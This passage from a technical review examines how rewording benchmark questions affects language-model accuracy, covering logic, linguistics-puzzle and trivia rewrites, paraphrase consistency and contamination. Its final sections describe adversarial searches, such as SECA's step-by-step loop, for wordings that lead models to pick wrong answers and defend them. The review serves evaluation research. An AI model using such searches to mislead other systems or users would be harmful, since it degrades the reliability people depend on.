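Only the number series clearly comes from a fixed program. GPT-4o rewrote the logic and family problems using prompts that listed the permitted substitutions. For the directions task, Borah and colleagues describe a short Python program but also print a GPT-4o prompt, so it isn't clear which produced the questions.

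For the logic task they also used Prover9, a program that proves theorems automatically. GPT-4o wrote each rewrite both in English, for the models under test to read, and in formulas, for Prover9 to check. Only the human reviewers could notice if the English and the formulas differed in meaning.

The guarantee fails in some of the printed examples. "Humans are mammals" becomes a sentence denying that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. An "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the rewrite also asserts that something is not an animal. That addition is harmless, but it means the two sentences aren't equivalent.

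Other changes matter more. Borah and colleagues print one GPT-5 failure for each task, and in three of the four the rewrite had changed the question:

- In a logic problem about the Legend of Zelda, selling a million copies is originally enough to put a game in the Top 10. The rewrite makes it "a necessity" instead. GPT-5 replied that a million sales did not guarantee a place, which is correct for the rewrite, and Borah and colleagues faulted it for reversing the implication.
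- A family puzzle describes a boy as the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with "greatgrandfather's only grandson", a phrase that the key assigns to "father". The boy is now the son of the only son of V's father. If V is a man, that is V's own son, which was GPT-5's answer.
- In a directions puzzle, two people set off in opposite directions and meet after 3 km. The rewrite leaves out the opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both started north and answered 4 km.

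The fourth failure is a real error by GPT-5. In the series 1, 2, 6, 15, ?, 56, 92, each step adds the next square number. GPT-5 worked out that the missing term was 31 but answered 141, the number that would follow 92.

Some entries in the family key would change the meaning even if GPT-4o applied them perfectly. "Grandfather's only son" implies that the father had no brothers, and "father's grandson", which replaces "son", could also mean a nephew. Borah and colleagues report that two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions of the questions. Anyone would probably need to know the intended answers to score that highly on rewrites like these.

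Some of the scores also look unreliable, probably because somebody copied the wrong rows. In the results for smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick have identical logic scores before and after rewriting under all three prompts, and GPT-4o mini's series scores match GPT-4o's exactly.

That leaves the number series as the best evidence in LogiQAte. Two of the thinking models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, lost only 2 or 3 points there, although GPT-5 lost 17. The models without thinking lost about 20 points, most of their original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 15% to 2%, but 15% is so low for that model that something else may have gone wrong, such as the format of its answers.

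*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) also used exact substitutions and found small losses. Models had to work out successive states of games from formal rules in which the researchers had renamed the symbols. Ordinary dictionary words lowered scores the most and random strings the least, so the misleading meanings of the new names apparently caused more trouble than their unfamiliarity.

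*LGMT* (2026) describes a stricter method for logic problems. Its tool represents each premise as a syntax tree and applies a fixed rewriting rule to the tree, leaving all other premises unchanged. When a user adds a new rule, the tool applies it to five sample problems and uses the Z3 solver to check whether each result is equivalent to its source. If any of them fails, the tool rejects the rule. Passing five samples doesn't prove that a rule is sound in general, but the check would probably have caught entries such as "father's grandson" for "son" if somebody had written them as formulas.

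### Respelling a language

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled their rewrites much more tightly. They started from 82 problems set by the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver has to work out the rules of the language and use them to translate something new. Solvers don't need to know the language already, but a model that does can skip the reasoning.

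To prevent this, Khouja and colleagues respelled each language by swapping its letters. They couldn't swap them at random, because some puzzles depend on how sounds are related. One problem uses the Turkish suffix meaning "without", which is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The vowels in each pair are pronounced with similar positions of the lips and tongue, so the respelling has to keep each pair together, but it can replace one pair with another.

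In a simplified example using ordinary Turkish words, the vowel pair e/i becomes o/u, o/u becomes ö/ü, ö/ü becomes a/ı, and a/ı becomes e/i. The benchmark also permutes consonants.

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| house, homeless | ev, evsiz | ov, ovsuz |
| salt, unsalted | tuz, tuzsuz | tüz, tüzsüz |
| milk, without milk | süt, sütsüz | sıt, sıtsız |
| taste, tasteless | tat, tatsız | tet, tetsiz |

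A solver can find the same rule in either column. Exchanging only i and u would produce *ev, evsuz* and remove the resemblance between the two vowels, which helps a solver spot the rule.

Khouja and colleagues wrote a separate set of permitted exchanges for each problem, and a program then applied them to the problem and its answer together. People had to decide which sounds mattered, so the guarantee depends partly on their expertise. The researchers left unchanged people's names and any borrowed words that solvers might need to recognise, and they removed the names of the languages. The benchmark has up to six respellings of each problem, for a total of 1,203 questions containing 6,995 sub-questions, including the originals.

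### What the respelling cost

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled ones, at 48%. Thinking improved scores substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the respelled problems with thinking and 30% without it.

Much of the loss seems to occur because respelling keeps models from using what they already know of the languages. Scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. Khouja and colleagues also removed the example translations from the prompts, which made the problems impossible to solve by reasoning. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original sub-questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. It produced a correct Welsh sentence for "A doctor went to Wales" because it knew Welsh.

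The models might also have seen the published solutions during training. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave four models five problems from the 2025 competition before those problems appeared online:

| Model | Original | Respelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 10% | 8% |

All four scores fell, so memorised solutions can't be the whole explanation. Five problems are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the models could still have known something about the languages.

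Respelling may also make a problem harder to read. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people one of six easy problems, half in the original spelling and half respelled. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the problems were so hard for these volunteers that only half of them beat random guessing. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the six problems could still be solved by the same steps, though one thought the new spellings made them slightly harder.

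The comparison with models is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures for the same six problems. In the first, the models' average falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, more than twice the human loss of 5.8 points. In the second, it falls from 45% to 37%, and the thinking models also lose 5.8 points. If the second set is right, the unfamiliar spelling could explain the thinking models' entire loss on these problems.

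Unusual letter sequences also change how the software divides words into tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested the effect of this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by inserting a dash between all the letters. The dashes did not help with the respelled problems, where its score fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, but they cut its score on the originals from 8.7% to 5.1%, nearly as low. The model may therefore do better on the original spelling partly because it recognizes familiar chunks of letters, but the scores are too low to be sure.

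GPT-5 averaged 48%, but counting only each question's lowest score across spellings reduced this to 29%. This second measure resembles strict accuracy but gives partial credit for sub-questions. Knowledge of the original language can't explain much of the gap, since all the respellings hide which language it is. Some of the gap would appear even if a model answered the same version several times, because thinking models don't always give the same answer.

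Models have since become much better at such puzzles. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on unseen problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The official jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among the human contestants. Removing language names and background information lowered its automatic score by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. These languages appear very little on the web, so there was less knowledge to exploit. Sánchez and colleagues didn't respell the words, so their results don't show whether Opus 4.8 would score as well if they had.

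### What equivalence guarantees

An equivalent rewrite has the same answer as the original question, but finding it may take more or less effort. All statements that can't be false are logically equivalent, including trivial ones and ones that take a computer hours to verify. A nested chain of negations takes more steps to work out than the plain sentence, and a coded number series has to be decoded before it can be solved.

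Equivalent rewrites can also be simpler than the original. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) merges the rules that green things are cold and that blue things are cold into one rule that anything green or blue is cold. A benchmark with both simpler and more complex rewrites could separate the two explanations. Scores should rise on the simpler versions if models struggle with longer derivations, but fall on both if models depend on the original wording.

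Language puzzles are meant to test reasoning, so LINGOLY-TOO respells them to keep models from relying on what they already know of the language. But trivia questions are meant to test memory, and respelling "telephone" would hide the word a model needs to recall Bell. A lower score on the respelled puzzles therefore shows that the original score partly reflected knowledge of the language, not that the model's recall of facts is unstable.

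### Why trivia questions have no equally strict rule

A logical law works whatever P and Q stand for, so nobody has to know anything about rain to apply it. Replacing a name with a description is different. Suppose D is the description "the device that lets people converse over long distances". Substituting D into "Who invented the telephone?" preserves the answer only if

the telephone = D

This equation is an additional fact about the world that does not follow from logic alone. The person writing the question must use it to make the substitution, and the model must then use it to undo the substitution, just as it must take an extra step to answer a two-step question.

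More careful descriptions don't remove the problem. "The device that Bell patented in 1876" identifies the telephone better, but it depends on another fact and gives away the answer. Even near-synonyms can fail. "Capital" and "seat of government" usually refer to the same city, but the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam and its government sits in The Hague.

A researcher could put the equation in the prompt, as Borah and colleagues did with the planet key, for example by defining "the device" as the telephone and then asking who invented the device. The model would need no further fact from memory, so any drop in accuracy would come from the extra step. But the prompt would then name the telephone, so the question would no longer be disguised.

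Grammatical changes come closest to a strict rule for keeping the answer the same. "Who invented the telephone?" and "Who was the inventor of the telephone?" contain the same name and relation, and a reader needs to know only English to see that they match. No tool like Prover9 exists for English grammar, so someone still has to check each pair, but there is far less to check than in a rewrite full of descriptions and decoys.

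## Experiments with ordinary paraphrases

A strict paraphrase adds no indirect descriptions or decoys, so a harder question can't explain a wrong answer. Researchers have reworded tens of thousands of benchmark questions this way. Average accuracy usually fell by a few points at most, far less than on ObfusQA, but many individual answers changed.

### A large test with multiple-choice questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects; ARC-Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA cover science; RACE tests reading comprehension; and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered the original and all five paraphrases.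 Every version had the same four answer options in the same order, and a model's answer was the option number to which it assigned the highest probability.

On average, the models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave three different answers for 1.6–4.8% of questions and all four answers for fewer than 1%.

Six very weak models probably make these figures look too good. Four of them, including both versions of BLOOM, have the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, and the other two differ by one point on one benchmark. All six most likely chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent. If so, the other 28 models gave more than one answer to about 18% to 36% of questions. The repeated answers would also help explain a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. Among models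 with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones were more consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models accuracy and consistency rose together (0.79).

The researchers conclude that accuracy dropped significantly, but the size of the drop is unclear. Average accuracy over all models was 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. On the original questions, it was 59% if every benchmark counts equally and 55% if every question does. The researchers don't specify which kind of average the 54% is, so the drop could be about 5 points or less than 1.

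On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on reworded questions, 5 did about the same and 1 did better, but a model could be counted as worse after a very small loss. Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 random mixes of original and reworded questions, and counted a model as worse if its score on the original questions was above the middle half of its scores on the mixes. With about 14,000 questions, a model's score barely varies from mix to mix. Even if it answered a fifth of the questions correctly in half their wordings, the standard deviation would be only 0.2 percentage points, so a loss of a quarter of a point would be enough to count as worse.

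Rankings of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that they put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Among 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs changed order. But these models' average accuracy ranges from 24% to 87%, and most pairs are so far apart that a change of a few points could not reverse their order. A high τ is therefore little help in judging which of two similar models is better.

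No human checked the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues inferred their quality from the models' behaviour, partly because each added paraphrase increased the number of different answers. But that number can't fall as answers are added, whatever the quality of the paraphrases, and a faulty paraphrase would raise it fastest. GPT-4o mini was also told to avoid negations, which is hard to do when a question asks which option is *not* true. Some answers may therefore have changed correctly, because the paraphrase altered the question's meaning.

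In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded the answer options of multiple-choice questions rather than the questions themselves. They scored models by the probability of each option's text, a common method for models that can't yet follow instructions. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised a small English model's accuracy on easy science questions by about 8 points. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the correct option got the best of up to six scores and each wrong option got one. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Janeiro and colleagues therefore propose giving every option the best score among its paraphrases.

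### Small changes in the average, many changes in the answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues used free-form questions and checked their paraphrases much more carefully. They tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions) and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, following tips such as reordering the clauses or sounding casual, and the researchers discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. GSM8K problems had an average of 8.4 paraphrases each.

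These are the results of three models on the factual questions, in percent:

| Dataset | Model | Original wording | Average | Strict | Any wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 22.5 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
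| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 70.6 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 82.0 |

The strict figures for mathematics are less reliable, because the paper gives two for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%.

With ordinary paraphrases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a relative 12% on SimpleQA and about 1% on TruthfulQA. On ObfusQA it fell by about half. SimpleQA's questions are obscure and most of ObfusQA's are easy, so GPT-4o should, if anything, be more stable on ObfusQA's facts. Plain rewording therefore explains only a small part of the drop on ObfusQA, and most of the loss must come from what the rewrites add or hide.

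Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording, it answered only 38% correctly in every wording (7.6/19.8, with 7.6 from the strict column). For GPT-4.1, the figure was 65%. A single correct answer to an obscure question is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer correctly when the question is reworded.

Average accuracy doesn't show these changes because gains and losses cancel out. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording. Faghih and colleagues compared the verdict on each original question with the most common verdict on its paraphrases. About 45 questions went from right to wrong and about 46 from wrong to right, so accuracy moved only from 38.3% to 38.4%.

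The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose verdict changed in this way. For Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA it was 23.1%, although accuracy did not change. The paper's summary describes mismatches as switches between correct and incorrect answers, but a verdict could also be "not attempted". Of this model's 385 questions, 22 changed from correct to not correct and 22 changed the other way. The other mismatches, about 45, were switches between a false answer and no answer, which matter to a user but do not show whether the model can recall the fact.

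Abstentions also explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on the SimpleQA paraphrases. Its correct answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4%, but its false answers fell further, from 24.4% to 19.1%, while its abstentions rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. Llama 3 8B gave slightly more false answers on the paraphrases and abstained slightly less often.

### Why any-wording accuracy keeps rising

On multiple-choice questions, guessing raises any-wording accuracy quickly as the number of wordings grows. A model that guesses at random among four options for each of k wordings has an any-wording accuracy of 1 − 0.75ᵏ and a strict accuracy of 0.25ᵏ.

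| Number of wordings | Average | Any wording | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 25% | 90% | 0.002% |

Judged by any-wording accuracy over eight wordings, this model would appear to know nine facts out of ten. A model that always picks the second option also averages about 25%, but its any-wording and strict accuracy stay at that level regardless of the number of wordings. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

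Lucky guesses are much rarer on free-form questions. With thinking turned on, Qwen 3 1.7B attempted about 78% of the SimpleQA paraphrases and got 1.4% of them right, and its any-wording accuracy was 4.7%. Blind guessing succeeds too rarely to explain why GPT-4.1's any-wording accuracy is 11 points above its accuracy on the original wording, but informed guessing might explain it.

Faghih and colleagues tried to recover these extra answers by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models got more questions right, but some mainly guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its false answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the answers it gave were less likely to be right. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in false answers, which is better evidence that it had knowledge the original wording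 failed to bring out.

In a follow-up with more than twenty models and six benchmarks, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, kept the number of wordings equal by calculating the results for five wordings drawn at random from those available. If a model is right in c of a question's m wordings, the chance that all k drawn wordings succeed is

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

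where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). A model that is right in 6 of 8 wordings is certain to succeed at least once in five, but has only an 11% chance of succeeding every time (6/56).

Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have average MMLU scores within 0.1 points of each other, but over five wordings, Llama 3 8B is 10.0 points higher in strict accuracy and 9.3 points lower in any-wording accuracy. Someone who must trust the first answer might therefore prefer Llama 3, while Llama 3.1 might appeal to those who can check answers and ask again.

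Such reversals occurred in 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. This is partly expected from how the measures are defined. With two wordings, any-wording and strict accuracy always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, the one that scores higher on one measure must score lower on the other. With five wordings, the relationship is weaker but still present. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had gaps of more than 2 points on both measures, in opposite directions.

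Across six sizes of Qwen 3, thinking raised strict accuracy on TruthfulQA from 13.7% to 23.9%. It lowered strict accuracy on MMLU from 51.6% to 40.6%, though average accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 3 points.

### Asking the same question again

If a model gives different answers to eight paraphrases, it might also have given different answers to the original question asked eight times. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher should ask the original question as many times as there are paraphrases, with the same settings and scoring, and calculate the same measures for both. Suppose a model scores 38% when asked once, and its strict accuracy is 30% over eight repeats and 25% over eight paraphrases. Of the 13-point drop from 38% to 25%, 8 points also occur when the wording stays the same, so only 5 are due to the change in wording.

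*Same Question, Different Answers* has no such control. It relied on deterministic decoding, which should give the same answer each time a question is repeated. In practice, the software that runs a model can produce tiny arithmetic differences between runs, and one changed token can change the rest of an answer. When Faghih and colleagues repeated questions under deterministic decoding in the follow-up, between 0.2% and 4.9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with up to 16.4% when the wording changed.

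This background noise matters for strong models on easy questions. GPT-4.1 mini's mismatch rate on GSM8K was 2.7% with the original paraphrases and 1.35% after GPT-5 had also vetted them. When the researchers reran the original problems, 1.0% of the verdicts changed, so at most a small part of GPT-4.1 mini's instability on these problems seems to come from wording. The same does not hold for weaker models such as GPT-3.5, whose mismatch rate stayed near 12.7% after the stricter vetting.

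The follow-up also includes a full version of the control, which repeats every wording rather than only the original, in case answers to the original are unusually stable. Four models answered 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to one wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it was right about 1% of the time and so had few correct answers to lose.

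For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings 17.2% of the time. More than a third of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without any rewording. The rest has a simple interpretation. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly in a given wording. Two answers to that wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over wordings and comparing the result with the rate for different wordings gives

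(disagreement across wordings) − (disagreement within a wording) = 2 × (variance of p across wordings)

Here the difference is 10.6 points, so the average variance is about 0.053. A question's variance is largest, at about 0.25, when the model always succeeds on half the wordings and always fails on the other half. At least about a fifth of the questions must therefore depend on wording, and more if the dependence is milder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers, and wording adds a third component.

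The control also corrects any-wording and strict accuracy. Using five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised any-wording accuracy by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered strict accuracy by 0.5 to 11.3 points. So wording affects whether these models produce a fact, but the effect is smaller than the gap between strict and any-wording accuracy, because part of that gap is due to chance.

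Even the share of mixed results due to wording may not depend on how the question itself is worded. When Hua and colleagues changed the prompt template but not the questions, GPT-4.1 mini had mixed results on 12% of SimpleQA questions. Paraphrasing the questions gave mixed results on 14% (22.5 − 8.4). The 12% figure comes from only 50 questions, but it suggests that almost any edit to the prompt can change an answer that was already uncertain.

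### Do models remember the original wording?

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, which is called contamination. A model that has memorised a question and its answer should do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) treats a loss of accuracy on reworded MMLU questions as one of three signs of contamination. The other two are the presence of the questions on the web and the ability of models to reconstruct them. The paper estimates that 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated.

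Faghih and colleagues object that models also get questions right in a paraphrase after missing them in the original wording, which memorisation of the original can't explain. This is a good argument against blaming contamination for all the changes, but it doesn't rule contamination out. If contamination favoured the original wording, models should lose more correct answers than they gain when questions are paraphrased. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, losses and gains were about equal, so the original wording had no visible advantage.

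GSM8K looked more suspicious at first, because all 13 models lost 3 to 6 points. But people disagreed with the automatic equivalence check on nearly 8% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed, so faulty paraphrases could have caused much of the loss. The follow-up used a stricter check, and the average loss for the six Qwen 3 models shrank from 5.4 points to 2.1, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different sets of problems. On MMLU, the same six models averaged 70.1% on the original questions and 70.7% over all wordings. If Qwen 3 had memorised many MMLU questions, its answers were not tied to the original wording.

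Lunardi and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing older and newer benchmarks. More models lost accuracy on the older ones, as expected if models had memorised the questions, but the correlation was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.8 to be statistically significant.

Steady scores under rewording don't prove that a model is free of contamination. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's level on the original MMLU, GSM8K and a programming benchmark, so memorising the original questions may well help a model answer paraphrases too.

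### A dataset of questions chosen for inconsistency

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) set out to collect questions whose wording affects how models answer. Choi started with 31,610 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write one paraphrase of every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders, giving 24 answers per question.

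A wording passed if Llama was right in all eight orders. Choi kept a question only if one or two of its three wordings passed. This left 10,274 questions, which Choi split into parts for training and testing. Concentrating on unstable questions makes sense because one aim was to fine-tune models to be more consistent.

RoParQ cannot be used to estimate how common inconsistency is, because it includes only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered inconsistently. Before this selection, the model was inconsistent on 24% of the general knowledge questions and 39% of the mathematics questions.

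Even the shares before selection are hard to interpret, because the rule is so strict about option order. A model that is right 95% of the time whatever the wording, with independent errors, would pass a given wording (answer correctly in all eight option orders) with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that it passes one or two of three wordings is then 1 − 0.66³ − 0.34³, or about 67%, so about two thirds of the questions would count as inconsistent even though wording had no effect. Real errors are not independent, but only a control could show how much of the inconsistency comes from option order. One such control would test the original wording three times, each time with a separate set of eight orders.

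Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, it takes a model's accuracy in each of the three wordings and calculates the standard deviation of the three figures. The score is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A higher XParaCon score means more consistent answers, and the score rises by one point each time the average standard deviation halves. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all eight orders for two wordings and in four of the eight for the third. Its accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. If every question had this standard deviation, XParaCon would be 2.1.

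| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Mathematics: accuracy | XParaCon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 2.19 | 73.8% | 1.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 2.66 | 34.4% | 2.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 3.27 | 93.4% | 3.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 3.43 | 95.9% | 5.16 |

On general knowledge, these scores correspond to an average standard deviation of 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. XParaCon does not reward correct answers, so a model that got every answer wrong would have a standard deviation of zero and an infinite score. Mistral 7B can therefore score higher than Llama 3.1 8B in mathematics with less than half its accuracy.

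Llama 3.1 8B also has the lowest XParaCon of the ten models on both subjects, but Choi used its inconsistent answers to pick the questions. That selection would give Llama the lowest score even if it were no less consistent than other models of its size. The scores can still show how the other models compare on questions that Llama answers inconsistently, but a fair comparison that includes Llama needs a random sample of the original 31,610 questions.

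## Searching for the wording that makes a model fail

Programs wrote the paraphrases in the experiments above without any information about how the tested models would answer. Other researchers try many wordings, check how the model responds to each, and keep the most damaging ones. These searches test whether a damaging wording exists, not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

### The worst wording and the average wording

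Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 99% of its possible wordings. Its average accuracy on that question is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because some wordings fail. Someone who asks once will almost always get the right answer, while someone who tries 270 wordings has a 1 − 0.99²⁷⁰ = 93% chance of finding one that fails, if the errors are independent.

For a fixed list of wordings, worst-case accuracy is the same as strict accuracy. A search has no fixed list, so its result depends on how long it runs and which wordings the researchers allow. If a search finds no wording that makes the model fail, a longer one still might.

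*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two measures on general requests, such as writing a story, rather than factual questions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. A judge model then estimated the chance that each reply was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. For Llama 2 70B, this chance averaged 29.2% over all eleven wordings. It was 54.9% when only the best wording of each request counted, and 9.4% when only the worst did. Some of this gap would appear without any rewording, because replies to the same request also differ in quality.

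The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For k models, it can be converted into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models:

average ρ = (kW − 1) / (k − 1)

For all seven models, W was 0.238, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.11 between models. The two Gemma models' rankings had a correlation of 0.10. Cao and colleagues class the pair's W of 0.548 as strong agreement, but W averages 0.5 for two unrelated rankings. A wording that makes one model fail may therefore not affect another, although chance variation in the replies would also lower these correlations.

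### How SECA searches

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, searched for rewordings of MMLU questions that lead a model to pick a wrong option. The search needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to the options:

1. Take the wrong option to which the model gives the highest probability as the target.
2. Have GPT-4.1 nano write three rewordings of each current candidate. At the start, the only candidate is the original question.
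3. Discard every rewording that doesn't give the target a higher probability than the best one so far.
4. Have GPT-4.1 mini check whether the remaining rewordings are equivalent to the original question, and discard those that are not.
5. Keep the three candidates that give the target the highest probability, and return to step 2.

The search looks for the wording x with the largest log P(y | x), where y is the target, among wordings that the checker accepts as equivalent to the original question x₀. It runs for up to 30 rounds of nine rewordings each, or up to 270 rewordings per question.

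One example rewords "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The model's answer changed from 12 to 8, with a garbled calculation to support the 8. The paraphrase is fair, though the question tests algebra rather than memory.

Liang and colleagues kept only questions on which every model in their main experiment gave the correct option the highest probability, which left 347 questions across 16 subjects. Each model then had 30 trials per question at a temperature of 1, so its answers could vary. SECA succeeded on a question if, in at least one trial, the model picked a wrong option and defended it with an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as a hallucination.

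To control for chance, the researchers also repeated each original question 30 times. In a comparison on 218 questions, Llama 3.1 8B failed at least once on 81% of them with SECA's wording and on 64% with the original, so most of SECA's apparent success against Llama didn't require rewording. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 37% and 10%.

The results for a single trial show the effect of wording more clearly. These are averages over the 16 subjects, calculated from the results for each subject:

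| Model | One trial: original | One trial: SECA | 30 trials: original | 30 trials: SECA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 29% | 6% | 34% |

The GPT-4 figures come from only the first 30% of the questions. GPT-4's failure rate with SECA's wording is nearly the same for one trial as for 30, so on most questions it either fails nearly every time or not at all. Random sampling can't explain that pattern, so either the new wording reliably misleads GPT-4 or it has changed the question's meaning.

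Liang and colleagues found that SECA was less effective in some subjects that depend mainly on knowledge, including law, philosophy, chemistry and machine learning. Within 30 trials, GPT-4o mini failed on 7% of international law questions and 46% of mathematics questions. It also failed on 46% of clinical knowledge questions, so the pattern doesn't hold for every knowledge-based subject. Still, SECA's overall rates probably overstate how easily rewording disrupts factual recall. The researchers didn't test models that reason before answering.

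### What the checker lets through

Two people reviewed a sample of rewordings to test the checker's verdicts. One accepted 77% of the pairs the checker had passed, the other accepted 68%, and neither accepted any pair the checker had rejected. These results are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker passed 31 and the two people accepted 24 and 21. With so few pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points.

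If the same proportion of SECA's successes were faulty and did not count, Qwen's 37% would fall to between 25% and 29%, still well above the 10% for repeating the original question. Llama's 81% would fall to between 55% and 63%, below its 64% for the original. This correction is too harsh in one respect, because Llama would have failed on many of those questions anyway.

The search keeps the rewordings that most favour a wrong option, and changing a question's meaning is an easy way to change its answer. The checker's mistakes may therefore be more common among the final wordings than among the pairs that people reviewed.

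Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, show how far a search can exploit a loose check on whether a reworded question keeps its meaning. They swapped individual words, at first requiring only that the new question score at least 0.75 for similarity to the original. This made two small models fail on every question they had answered properly. A stricter equivalence judge then rejected most of the new questions, and the success rates of the attack fell to 7% for one model and 15% for the other. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.99 produced fewer initial successes, but more of them survived the stricter judge. The samples appear to have been tiny, at roughly 15 questions per model, but the drop is large.

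Liang and colleagues print a series of rewordings that shows how meaning can drift in small steps. It starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" The third rewording asks for an "ancient species of plant", and the last asks "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The last version lacks the useful clue "wild", and "historical" is misleading because the answer, teosinte, still grows wild. Someone who knows the answer would probably accept each step, but a model that gives two plants similar probabilities could reasonably change its answer.

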